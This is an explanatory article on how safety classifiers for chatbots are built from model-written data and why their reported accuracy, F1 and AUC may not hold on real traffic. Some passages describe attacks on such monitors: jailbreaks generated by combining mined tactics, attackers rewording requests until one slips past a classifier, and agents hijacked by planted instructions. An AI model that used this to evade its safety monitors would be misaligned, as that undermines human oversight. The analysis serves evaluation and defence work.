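# Safety classifiers trained and tested on model-generated data: how valid are their reported scores?

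## What are safety classifiers, and why are they built from model-written text?

A safety classifier is a model that labels messages to or from an AI system as allowed or disallowed under a policy. Companies that run chatbots use one to screen what users type, and often another to screen the chatbot's replies. The policy is usually a list of forbidden categories, such as violence, self-harm, fraud or malware, with notes on the limits of each category.

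Most of these classifiers learn from labelled examples, and other language models now write a large share of them, including harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and replies to both. Examples that a model wrote, rewrote or assembled, rather than collected from a system's users, are called synthetic data, and the model that wrote them is the generator. Developers often test on synthetic data too. A score of 90% then describes how well the classifier sorts a generator's writing, but doesn't show whether it sorts users' messages equally well. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier trained partly on generated conversations, warns that these may carry the generator's biases and that good benchmark results do not guarantee safety in open-ended use.

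### From message to decision

Suppose a user asks a household assistant, "How do I kill the wasps under my roof?" Before the assistant receives the message, the application pastes it into a template together with a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and sends the whole to the classifier. The French company Mistral built its classifier Shieldstral this way, and its technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), gives the scoring rule. The classifier is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The rule ignores all of them except "yes" and "no":

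s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the logarithms of the two probabilities. If z_yes is −3.0 and z_no is −0.1, the score s is about 0.05. The threshold is the score above which the system flags a message. Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5, so it doesn't flag the message about wasps. If the score had been 0.8, the application could have blocked the message or passed it to a human reviewer, depending on what the operator had chosen.

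The reply then gets its own check, usually with the question included, because an innocent question can get a dangerous answer and a refusal is harmless even if the request was not.

Shieldstral is a guard model, meaning a language model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to act as a safety classifier on prompts, responses or both. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it monitors, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. Since the model computes them anyway, a probe needs little extra computation. It still needs labelled examples to learn from, so synthetic data raises the same question for probes as for guard models.

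A prompted language model needs no training examples for the policy it applies. It receives the policy and the message together and returns a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model for this use and contrasts it with the traditional classifier, which has to infer the line between safe and unsafe from thousands of examples. The types now overlap, since Shieldstral is a fine-tuned guard model that also accepts a new policy in plain words.

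### Counting hits and mistakes

Every score in the literature on these classifiers comes from counts like the following, here for an invented test of 1,000 messages.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of messages that are harmful, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. A classifier can raise its recall by flagging more messages of both kinds, so *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of 19 moderation systems, reports the false positive rate beside recall.

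F1 compresses precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example it is 0.71. F1 changes with prevalence even when recall and the false positive rate stay where they are.

AUC is the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) report in *Granite Guardian* that IBM's guard models reach an AUC of 0.871 on harmful-content benchmarks, which means a harmful message outranks a harmless one in about 87 of 100 pairs. Calculating AUC doesn't require a threshold, but an operator has to pick one to deploy the classifier.

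The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, shows how much a classifier's score can depend on whether borderline text counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. The largest model's F1 on the ToxicChat benchmark is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, strict mode scores higher, at 91.4 against 76.0. The headline average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each benchmark. An operator has to choose one mode in advance, and with either mode used throughout, the average drops to about 86.

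### Why developers generate their examples

Harmful messages are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early moderation system, and reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At the self-harm rate, a team that labels messages at random must read about 2.5 million to collect 1,000 examples.

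When OpenAI used its current classifier to choose which messages to label, about 40% of the chosen messages were undesired, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. But this method requires an initial classifier, and for some categories the team had no data to train one, so it used GPT-3 to write the starting data from templates that specified the kind of text, the narrator and the writing level. The team later added synthetic examples to correct specific errors, such as a tendency to score the phrase "black women" as hateful.

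Markov and colleagues then measured how much each kind of data improved performance on real traffic. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For hateful content, training on about 90,000 public examples gave 0.417. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised that to 0.551, and then adding 60,000 labelled production messages raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the three figures were 0.063, 0.086 and 0.621. The production messages produced the larger gain in both categories, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the data's source, because each training set was larger than the one before and the synthetic examples targeted specific weaknesses. The generators of 2022 were also far weaker than today's.

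OpenAI could make that comparison because it had production traffic. A university group or a small company generally has none, and firms that do hold logs can rarely share them. Markov and colleagues, for example, withheld their production test set for privacy and legal reasons. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives privacy and the scarcity of harmful examples as reasons to generate data.

Safety data is also difficult to label. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, an NVIDIA release, that safety labels need specialised judgment, often from trained reviewers, which makes each example much more expensive than in ordinary language tasks. Because the material is objectionable, employers also owe annotators some care. NVIDIA generates examples for categories that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write.

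Policies also change, and they differ from one product to the next. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of content that suits a cybersecurity tool but would do harm on a mental-health platform. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* adds that new harms may force organisations to revise their rules quickly. A generator can write examples for a new rule as soon as the rule is written, whereas old logs need relabelling. Prompted models are another way to handle changing policies, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* recommends them where there are too few samples to train a classifier for each risk.

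### How a pipeline produces a dataset

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes its pipeline in full. The researchers wanted a guard model for finance, medicine and law, where jargon can hide a harmful request.

Developers start with a written policy and break it into categories so that the generator receives specific instructions. ExpGuard has 13 categories of harm. Its team also gathered 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote short and long harmful prompts around each term, using the Wikipedia abstract as context and one of more than 100 instruction templates. The harmless prompts also came from Wikipedia articles, on sensitive but safe topics. A harmless message that resembles a harmful one in topic or vocabulary is called a hard negative, and it keeps a classifier from treating a single word as proof of harm. The Qwen team also matches sentence structure,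 pairing a request for bomb-making instructions with a request for a cake recipe.

The next step is to generate replies, but well-aligned models decline to write harmful ones, which limits the choice of generator. Choi and colleagues used Mistral-7B, an older model that complies readily, for the compliant replies and Gemma-3-27B for the refusals. The Qwen team took its unsafe replies from base models, which have not had safety training. Alibaba's AAIG group, in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), included models whose safety training had been removed. In such a dataset, the label on a reply can correlate with which model wrote it. One precaution is to mix many generators, and *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), on guard models for AI agents, lists 74.

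Developers then reword and translate the examples. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI used a model to turn plain requests into jailbreaks, prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards, by combining two to seven tactics mined from real users' conversations. Mistral's pipeline rewrites safe text so that it breaks one chosen rule but not a neighbouring one. The Qwen team machine-translated its examples into 15 more languages and checked a sample by hand.

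Labelling and filtering usually go together. For ExpGuard, three models from different companies each assigned every example a category, and the team kept an example only if at least two models chose the same category. This removed 4.8% of the generated domain-specific examples. The filter makes the labels cleaner, but it removes the ambiguous examples, and users still send ambiguous messages.

The last step is to split the data into training and test sets. Google's team cut its pool down to 15,000 examples, trained on 10,500 and tested on the other 4,500, so the test examples come from the same generator and the same list of topics as the training examples. To test Shieldstral on unfamiliar policies, Mistral's developers drew up a separate list of categories and used different language models to write the examples. Shieldstral's F1 of 91.3% on that set therefore comes from a more demanding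 test, though still one of model-written text.

### What the main guard models contain

Developers vary widely in how much synthetic text they use for training. Six of the eight output guards compared in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, were trained wholly or partly on synthetic text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) used little synthetic text. Its developers generated about 1% of the training rows and took about another 8% from synthetic parts of other datasets. The table shows what the developers report. HH-RLHF, which appears twice, is a public Anthropic dataset of human-written prompts with model replies.

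| Guard model | Training data | Who labelled it | Developers' test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, from Rao and colleagues | 86,759 items: 87% synthetic, 11% written by annotators, 2% real user prompts | GPT-4 for the synthetic items, with a human audit of 500 | 1,725 synthetic pairs, three human labels each; public benchmarks |
| *ShieldGemma* | 10,500 examples from a pool that was 90% synthetic and 10% HH-RLHF | Three people per example | 4,500 examples from the same pool, with the same labelling; public benchmarks |
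| Granite Guardian, from Padhi and colleagues | HH-RLHF prompts with new model replies, plus synthetic data | Three people per item for about 8,000 HH-RLHF pairs and 2,000 synthetic pairs | Public benchmarks |
| Qwen3Guard, from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 1.19 million samples, human-annotated and synthetic | A vote of Qwen models for unlabelled data, with a small human-labelled set as reference | Public benchmarks; model reasoning traces with human labels |
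| *YuFeng-XGuard* | 2.8 million samples from public safety datasets; models wrote the missing replies | One language model, with a stronger one as verifier | Public benchmarks |
| *Shieldstral* | 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million public text, 4.4 million synthetic text, 4.5 million with images | The source datasets, with a language model as cross-check | Public benchmarks; a synthetic set for new policies |
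| Nemotron 3.5, from Singh and colleagues | Mostly real images with prompts and model replies; text datasets; synthetic jailbreaks and rare cases | In-house annotators for the image data | Public benchmarks |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* | 464,092 rows, about 9% synthetic | The source datasets | Evaluation sets that remain internal |

The percentages are hard to compare. Shieldstral's synthetic text is 8% of its total, but that counts only what Mistral generated. Public datasets can also be synthetic, as WildGuard's largely is. Nemotron 3.5 reuses a text dataset that NVIDIA describes as "synthetically curated". For some widely used systems, there is no figure to compare. The survey table in *TRACE* (2026) lists only "in-house data" for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with no sample count.

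A dataset can have human labels even if a model wrote most of its text. People labeled every ShieldGemma example, but a model wrote about nine tenths of the pool. Human annotators also disagree on some cases. WildGuard's three annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.50 on whether a reply was harmful, on a scale that measures agreement beyond chance and where 1 is complete agreement.

Public benchmarks can also consist of model-written text. The WildGuard test set contains only synthetic prompts and replies, and both the Qwen team and Singh and colleagues report scores on it. So even when a guard model scores well on a test its developers didn't help create, that test may contain only model-generated imitations of what users write.

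## What does a reported accuracy say about accuracy in use?

A reported accuracy of 95% is an average over the messages in one test set. Anyone who reads it as a forecast for a product assumes that the average over the product's own messages would come out the same. To see when that holds, let Q stand for the distribution that the test examples come from, and P for the distribution of deployment traffic, the messages that the classifier meets in actual use. Both are distributions over pairs of a message x and its correct label y. With f(x) for the classifier's verdict at its chosen threshold,

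accuracy on the test = E_Q[1{f(x) = y}]

accuracy in use = E_P[1{f(x) = y}]

Here E means the average over the named distribution, and 1{f(x) = y} is 1 when the verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong. If P and Q are the same, the two accuracies are equal, and a large enough test measures both. If P and Q differ, the accuracies may still be equal by chance, when mistakes that are too common in the test offset others that are too rare, but no one can tell this from the test alone.

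Splitting the average by class shows what has to match. With π for prevalence and FPR for the false positive rate,

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

Accuracy depends directly on prevalence, the share of messages that are harmful. It also depends on recall and the false positive rate, which are averages over many kinds of message and so vary with the mix within each class. All three depend on the rule for deciding which messages count as harmful. A synthetic test set can differ from real traffic in prevalence, mix and labelling rule at once.

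### A different prevalence

Suppose that Q(y) ≠ P(y), but that the messages within each class are alike, so Q(x | y) = P(x | y). *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to new data, uses the standard name for this, prior probability shift. Recall and the false positive rate carry over unchanged. Precision does not:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

A classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% has an accuracy and a precision of 95% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Developers of synthetic tests often balance the classes this way. *Poly-Guard*, for example, generates a harmless counterpart for its unsafe examples. If the same classifier screens a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, it catches 950 of those but also flags 5% of the other 999,000, which is 49,950 harmless messages. Its precision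 is then 950 out of 50,900, or about 1.9%.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Accuracy of a classifier that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 10% | 95% | 67.9% | 79.2% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 16.1% | 27.5% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 99.9% |

Accuracy stays at 95% in every row because this classifier is right equally often on harmful and harmless messages. The reported figure is therefore correct, but an operator can learn almost nothing from it about how many false alarms to expect.

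Real prevalence can be lower than 0.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that the company's automatic grader would mark about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with the GPT-5.6 Sol model as violating the harassment policy. At that prevalence, the classifier in the example would flag about 612 harmless turns for every harmful one. The operator may be able to handle the extra checks if a flag only sends the message to a slower and stronger model for a second look, but if a flag blocks the message, many people will get a refusal for no reason.

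A detector can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare, because AUC doesn't depend on prevalence. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*) audited eleven evaluations of classifiers that read the record of an AI agent's tool calls and flag agents that an attacker has taken over with planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors they trained had an AUC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

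This mismatch is the easiest to repair. If a developer publishes recall and the false positive rate, an operator can use the formula above to calculate precision at any prevalence. Operators rarely know their prevalence exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of prevalences.

### Why F1 scores from different test sets don't compare

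Prevalence affects F1 through precision:

F1 = 2 × π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR + π)

The classifier in the example has an F1 score of 79.2% on a test with 10% harmful messages. A worse classifier, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, has an F1 score of 84.2% on a test with 50% harmful messages. The second classifier misses a larger share of harmful messages and flags a larger share of harmless ones, but a reader who saw only the two F1 scores would choose it.

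Public benchmarks differ enough in their share of harmful items to change a classifier's F1 substantially. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for reviewing logged conversations and tests it on ten public benchmark sets. Harmful items make up 17% of the WildGuard response set and 100% of the HarmBench request set, so the HarmBench set can't measure false positives. On part of OpenAI's moderation benchmark, Mistral's Shieldstral had an F1 of 0.733. When the researchers resampled the harmful items until the two classes were the same size, the same classifier's F1 on the same messages rose to 0.886.

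A difference in prevalence between two tests can also exaggerate a failure. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, fine-tuned a Qwen3Guard model and tested it on new items from its training sources, then on items from two sources it had never seen. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 81.5%, while F1 fell from 91.3 to 36.9. These scores are possible only if harmful items made up at least 57% of the first test and at most 24% of the second. That difference would have lowered F1 even if recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same, so the drop in F1 doesn't measure how much ability the model lost.

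Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and (1 − FPR), avoids the problem, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing between language models that act as judges. But balanced accuracy doesn't predict the number of false alarms, and balanced accuracies from two test sets are comparable only if the sets differ in no important way except prevalence, according to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024).

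### A different mix of messages within each class

Usually it isn't. Here Q(x | y) ≠ P(x | y): harmful messages in the test are of different kinds from harmful messages in traffic, or the harmless ones are, or both. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each kind among harmful messages, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the classifier's recall on each,

recall = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

Suppose a classifier catches 98% of plain requests, such as "Write a program that secretly records keystrokes", and 60% of indirect ones, such as a request for the same program, supposedly to test a typing tutor. If 80% of the harmful messages in the test are plain, recall is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60% = 90.4%. If only 20% of the harmful messages in traffic are plain, recall falls to 67.6%. The classifier then misses 324 of every 1,000 harmful messages in traffic, compared with 96 in the test. Balanced accuracy also falls,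 and AUC can change because it averages over pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, so it depends on the mix of messages in each group.

The differences between kinds can be far larger than in this example. On the model-generated examples in *Poly-Guard*, Meta's Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 75.9% for cybersecurity and 3.8% for violations of rules drawn from the EU AI Act. Its overall recall on a test combining the two depends mostly on what share of each the test's developers chose to include.

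The harmless class also contains a mix, of ordinary records and hard negatives. The detector with the AUC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of the ordinary records and 38.7% of the hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 0.117 if every harmless record were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were a hard negative. A synthetic test full of hard negatives can therefore make a classifier look worse than it will be in use, a possibility that *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* also raises. A test full of plain harmful requests has the opposite effect, so an operator can't correct a synthetic score by subtracting a fixed amount.

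The mix of conversations in a test can differ from the mix in ordinary use even when all of them come from real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two measurements of how often GPT-5.5 breaks the harassment policy. On difficult conversations chosen from real use, 17.8% of its outputs were disallowed. On a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic, the estimate was about 0.056% of turns. Both sets came from users, and the roughly 300-fold difference reflects how OpenAI chose the conversations.

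To correct for the mix of messages in the test, a developer needs a separate score for each kind of message and an estimate of each kind's share of traffic. Importance weighting generalises this by weighting each test example in proportion to how common similar messages are in the logs, but it can't account for kinds of message that are missing from the test.

### A different labelling rule

The test's labels may also follow a different policy from the operator's. The reported accuracy is then how often the classifier agrees with the test's policy, while the operator needs to know how often it agrees with their own. If the two policies disagree on a share d of the messages, the two accuracies can differ by as much as d, even when measured on the same messages.

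A classifier might be 95% accurate by the test's labels when the test's labeling rule and the operator's policy disagree on 16% of messages (d = 16%). Judging those messages by the policy reverses which of the classifier's verdicts count as right. At best, all of its mistakes, which make up 5% of messages, are among them, so it gains 5 points, loses 11 and is 89% accurate under the policy. At worst, none of its mistakes are among them, so it loses 16 points and is 79% accurate.

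A d of 16% is realistic. Ovalle and colleagues had two language models relabel the public benchmarks under the team's 14-category policy, and both models disagreed with the original label for 16.0% of requests and 16.2% of responses. The benchmarks labeled most of these items harmful, but they were acceptable under the new policy. Removing them raised Iris Content Guard's average F1 on requests from 0.816 to 0.941. The exact percentage depends on the two models' judgment, and both models were also among the systems compared.

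Such disagreements can arise because policies differ. One question in the JailJudge dataset is about treating diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The reply explains how to do it, and the dataset labels the reply safe. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system that checks messages against a written policy, counts the reply as unsafe because its policy forbids presenting false information as fact. The paper treats the original label as an error, but a policy that covers only violence, crime and hate could reasonably allow the reply.

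Companies can have the same problem with their own tests. GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's test for hateful content, and the company traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Fixing such a mismatch requires relabeling the test under the policy the operator will enforce.

### Average traffic and deliberate attackers

P describes what users send, and most of them are not trying to defeat the classifier. An attacker doesn't draw a message from P at random. If A(x) is the set of rewordings of a harmful request x that the attacker could try, resistance to attack is

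E[min over x′ in A(x) of 1{f(x′) = harmful}]

The minimum is 1 only if the classifier catches every rewording. A classifier with 95% recall can still have a resistance near zero. If each of an attacker's attempts had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 40% of the time, and at least one of fifty would succeed 92% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker can learn from each failure.

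The two claims therefore need separate tests. *Poly-Guard* tested guard models on attacks that an algorithm had refined using feedback from the target model, and found that they remained vulnerable whatever their scores on ordinary items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of adaptive attacks in which the chatbot gets credit only if it withstands all n attempts, and shows how the success rate changes with n. A poor result on such a test doesn't mean that a system handles ordinary messages badly. OpenAI warns that its older models' low scores on prompts designed to make them fail don't represent their performance on production traffic.

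### What synthetic tests can do without estimating a rate

Developers can defend synthetic tests on the grounds that many decisions don't need an estimate of accuracy in use. A team may only want to know which of two classifiers is better, whether an update broke something, or whether the classifier recognises a harm that rarely appears in the logs. Each of these uses still places requirements on the test set, but less demanding ones than estimating accuracy in use does.

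Ranking classifiers by their scores on Q requires only that the better one on Q is also better on P. Both scores can be far too high, as long as they are too high by similar amounts. As Abbasi and colleagues note, earlier research often found an almost linear relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, which supports using scores this way. But the order can reverse when the mix of messages changes. For example, a rival to the classifier that catches 98% of plain requests and 60% of indirect ones might catch 92% and 75%. The original classifier leads by 90.4% to 88.6% when 80% of harmful messages are plain, but trails by 67.6% to 78.4% when 20% are. It leads only if more than about 71% are plain. A classifier that did better on every kind of message, without more false positives, would win under any mix, so separate scores for each kind are more useful than one average.

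Abbasi and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in model-generated agent records. A neural network that read the sequence of tools had an AUC 0.057 higher than a simpler model's when all the tools had appeared in training, but 0.113 lower when the researchers hid every tool's name. The labelling rule can also change the order. On the public request benchmarks with their original labels, Shieldstral had an average F1 of 0.819 and Iris Content Guard had 0.816. With the conflicting items removed, Shieldstral had 0.874 and Iris Content Guard had 0.941.

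The comparison should also use the false positive rate the operator can tolerate. On the Iris team's own test set, Iris Content Guard and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same F1 on requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. When Ovalle and colleagues set each threshold to flag at most 5% of safe requests, recall was 78.6% for Iris and 46.6% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a slightly stricter threshold discards many correct flags along with the false ones.

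Some evidence suggests that hard test sets don't reliably predict even the direction of a change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked whether OpenAI's tests had correctly predicted which types of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new chatbot. Among types whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, tests using difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Replaying a representative sample of past conversations with the new model did so 92% of the time. The difficult prompts came from real users, so this is evidence about selecting for difficulty and not direct evidence about machine-written text. It also concerns chatbots' replies, and classifiers may behave differently.

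Regression testing checks whether a new version fails where the old one succeeded, and involves no claim about P. It requires the same examples, labels and scoring method for both versions, and an item-by-item comparison of the results. If an update fixes 30 of 1,000 examples and breaks 20 others, accuracy rises by one point, and only the individual results show the 20 new failures. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on new models for this purpose, but cautions in the GPT-5.6 system card that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change.

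A generator can supply examples of rare harms that would take too long to collect from real traffic. The examples must be correctly labeled and resemble what someone attempting the harm would write. If the classifier misses most of them, it has a weakness worth fixing, but even if it catches them all, it may still miss real cases. The test also doesn't measure how often real cases occur.

Estimating a classifier's error rates in deployment requires a representative sample of current traffic, labels that follow the operator's own policy, and the threshold the operator will use. When harmful messages are rare, a simple random sample seldom contains enough of them to measure recall. Ovalle and colleagues describe their default threshold of 0.5 as a starting point and tell teams to choose their own using a labelled sample of their conversations, because the false positive rate in production may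 differ from the one in the test.

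## What else do classifiers learn from model-written examples?

A safety classifier learns whatever features separate harmful from harmless examples in its training data, and in model-written data some of those features have nothing to do with harm. An artifact is a feature that comes from how the text was produced, such as an opening phrase that the generator repeats across requests. An artifact becomes a shortcut when the classifier uses it to predict the label. A test set from the same pipeline contains the same artifacts, so a shortcut raises the test score too, and the score alone doesn't show whether the classifier relies on one.

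### Where artifacts come from

Models tend to write longer, less varied text than people do. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), a study of training on generated text, found that model-written responses were about three times as long as human ones on average, and that their vocabulary grew much more slowly as the sample got larger. Models also spell correctly and keep to one level of formality, which people typing into a chat window often don't. These traits matter mainly when one class has them more than the other. For example, if a team generates its harmful requests but collects its harmless ones from real users, a classifier can score well by flagging anything long and correctly spelled.

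Generators also overuse particular words. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had several models turn neutral sentences into toxic ones and compared the results with toxic text written by people. Qwen3-32B's most frequent swear word appeared 15,413 times, while the most common term in the human data appeared 6,080 times. A classifier trained on the generated text could learn to rely mainly on that one word to detect toxicity.

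Model-written examples also contain refusals and formatting quirks that a classifier can learn. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) gave eight models the same 155,380 prompts, each asking what a fictional character privately thinks of some identity group. Claude 3 Haiku produced usable text for 12.3% of them and Llama-3.1-8B for 99.2%. A keyword filter removed the open refusals, and a second filter caught subtler ones, such as a disclaimer or a general discussion of hate speech, in another 8.6% of outputs. Some models put the character's monologue in quotation marks or added stage directions, and a DeepSeek model often printed its reasoning first. The team removed all of this, but a pipeline with less filtering would pass it on to the classifier.

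Cleaning can't remove every trace of which model wrote a text. Six automatic judges labelled 18.7% of the Llama model's texts as hateful but only 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. Based on the team's counts, the three commercial models wrote about 5% of all the hateful texts and about 23% of the harmless ones. A classifier that recognised their style could therefore use it as some evidence that a text is harmless, regardless of the text's meaning. The link between style and label is stronger in a dataset like ExpGuard's, where one model wrote the compliant replies and another wrote the refusals.

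Generators also distort the content of abuse. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared generated cyberbullying conversations with ones that teenagers wrote in a role-play exercise. GPT-4o toned the abuse down, Grok-2 exaggerated it, and Llama-3.3-70B blurred the differences between bullies, victims and their supporters. Machine translation can add further distortion by leaving English phrasing in text that a native speaker of the target language would word differently.

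### A shortcut that scores 90%

Suppose a generator begins 90% of its harmful requests and 10% of its harmless ones with "I'm writing a story in which". On a balanced test set from the same generator, a rule that flags requests based only on this opening has 90% recall, a 10% false positive rate and 90% accuracy.

Suppose that 5% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones in deployment traffic begin this way. Recall and the false positive rate are then both 5%, so a flagged message is no more likely to be harmful than an unflagged one.

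A real classifier would also learn something about content. Say that an explicit request for a dangerous method appears in 80% of harmful messages and 20% of harmless ones, both in the synthetic pool and in traffic, and that within each class this is independent of the opening. The opening makes harm 9 times as likely relative to harmlessness (90% against 10%), and its absence makes it 9 times less likely. For the explicit request, the factor is 4. Starting from even odds, a classifier that has learned both cues perfectly gives these scores:

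| Stock opening | Explicit request | Odds of harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 36 | 0.97 |
| Yes | No | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| No | Yes | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| No | No | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags exactly the messages that have the opening. Although it has learned the content cue correctly, its verdicts match those of the crude rule, so its recall in traffic is the same 5%. A classifier trained on messages without the opening would score only 80% on the test, but its recall in traffic would also be 80%, with a false positive rate of 20%.

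Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would improve the first classifier, bringing its recall in traffic to 81% and its false positive rate to 24%. But the developer has no reason to make this change, because it lowers accuracy on the synthetic test from 90% to 85%.

### An early comparison across ten tasks

Whether real classifiers behave like the one in the example depends on how strong the artifacts are and how much else there is to learn. To find out, researchers usually train the same classifier on real text and on model-written text, then test both versions on real text. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* for ten tasks, from sorting news by topic to detecting humour. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 3,000 examples per label, either from instructions alone or with a few real examples to imitate. They then trained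 BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, on real text and, separately, on the same amount of synthetic text.

For BERT, training on text generated from instructions alone lowered macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) by an average of 18.6 points across the ten tasks. Showing the generator real examples reduced the drop to 8.0 points.

The loss was much larger for subjective tasks. The researchers ranked the tasks by having 54 crowd workers judge which of two tasks was more objective. For spam detection, near the objective end, macro-F1 fell from 97.2% with real training text to 93.8% with text generated from instructions alone. For humour, at the subjective end, it fell from 97.0% to 56.0%. Within most tasks, classifiers trained on synthetic text also did better on items whose label people agreed on, and this pattern was usually weaker for classifiers trained on real text. None of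 the ten tasks is safety classification, but judging whether a message is hateful or manipulative is more like judging humour than sorting news.

Classifiers trained on synthetic text also converged faster and were more prone to overfitting, which means fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, and by their measures the synthetic text was generally less varied than the real text. Learning shortcuts would produce the same pattern, since simple cues are quick to learn, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

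Real datasets also have artifacts, which complicates the comparison. In the sarcasm dataset, every sarcastic headline comes from *The Onion* and every other headline from *HuffPost*. A classifier trained on it can raise its test score by learning each outlet's house style. Some of the 38.8 points that BERT lost on this task may therefore reflect a shortcut that the real data contained and the synthetic data lacked. The general result also had one clear exception. On ironic tweets, the classifier trained on synthetic text that imitated real examples scored 81.5%, compared with 72.2% for the one trained on real text.

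GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and Li and colleagues themselves caution that their results may not carry over to better generators.

### Changing the writer and keeping the task

Kazemi, Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) come closest to isolating the effect of who writes the training messages in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, an earlier paper from the cyberbullying group. They tested all the classifiers on the same human-written messages. Accuracy was 81.5% after training on human messages with human labels, 79.1% when a model labelled the human messages, and 75.8% when a model also wrote the messages. About 2.4 points of the 5.7-point loss therefore came with the labels and 3.3 with the text. The "human" messages are again teenagers' role-play, so the loss on real bullying could be different.

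The same experiments show that testing a classifier on data from the same source as its training data can give a misleading score. During training, accuracy was often above 90% on held-out synthetic messages but usually below 83% on the human-written ones, a gap that a developer with only synthetic data would not have seen.

In PersonaHate, Zhang and colleagues further trained existing hate speech detectors on their synthetic data and measured the change in F1 on one model-written benchmark and three human-written ones. The table gives the changes in points.

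| Detector | HateBenchSet (model-written) | HateXplain (human) | Davidson (human) | MHS (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | +11.4 | +1.5 | +5.4 | −1.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | +9.0 | +2.0 | +2.7 | −2.6 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | +8.4 | −3.2 | −1.0 | +4.1 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | +4.4 | +2.4 | −6.2 | +1.3 |
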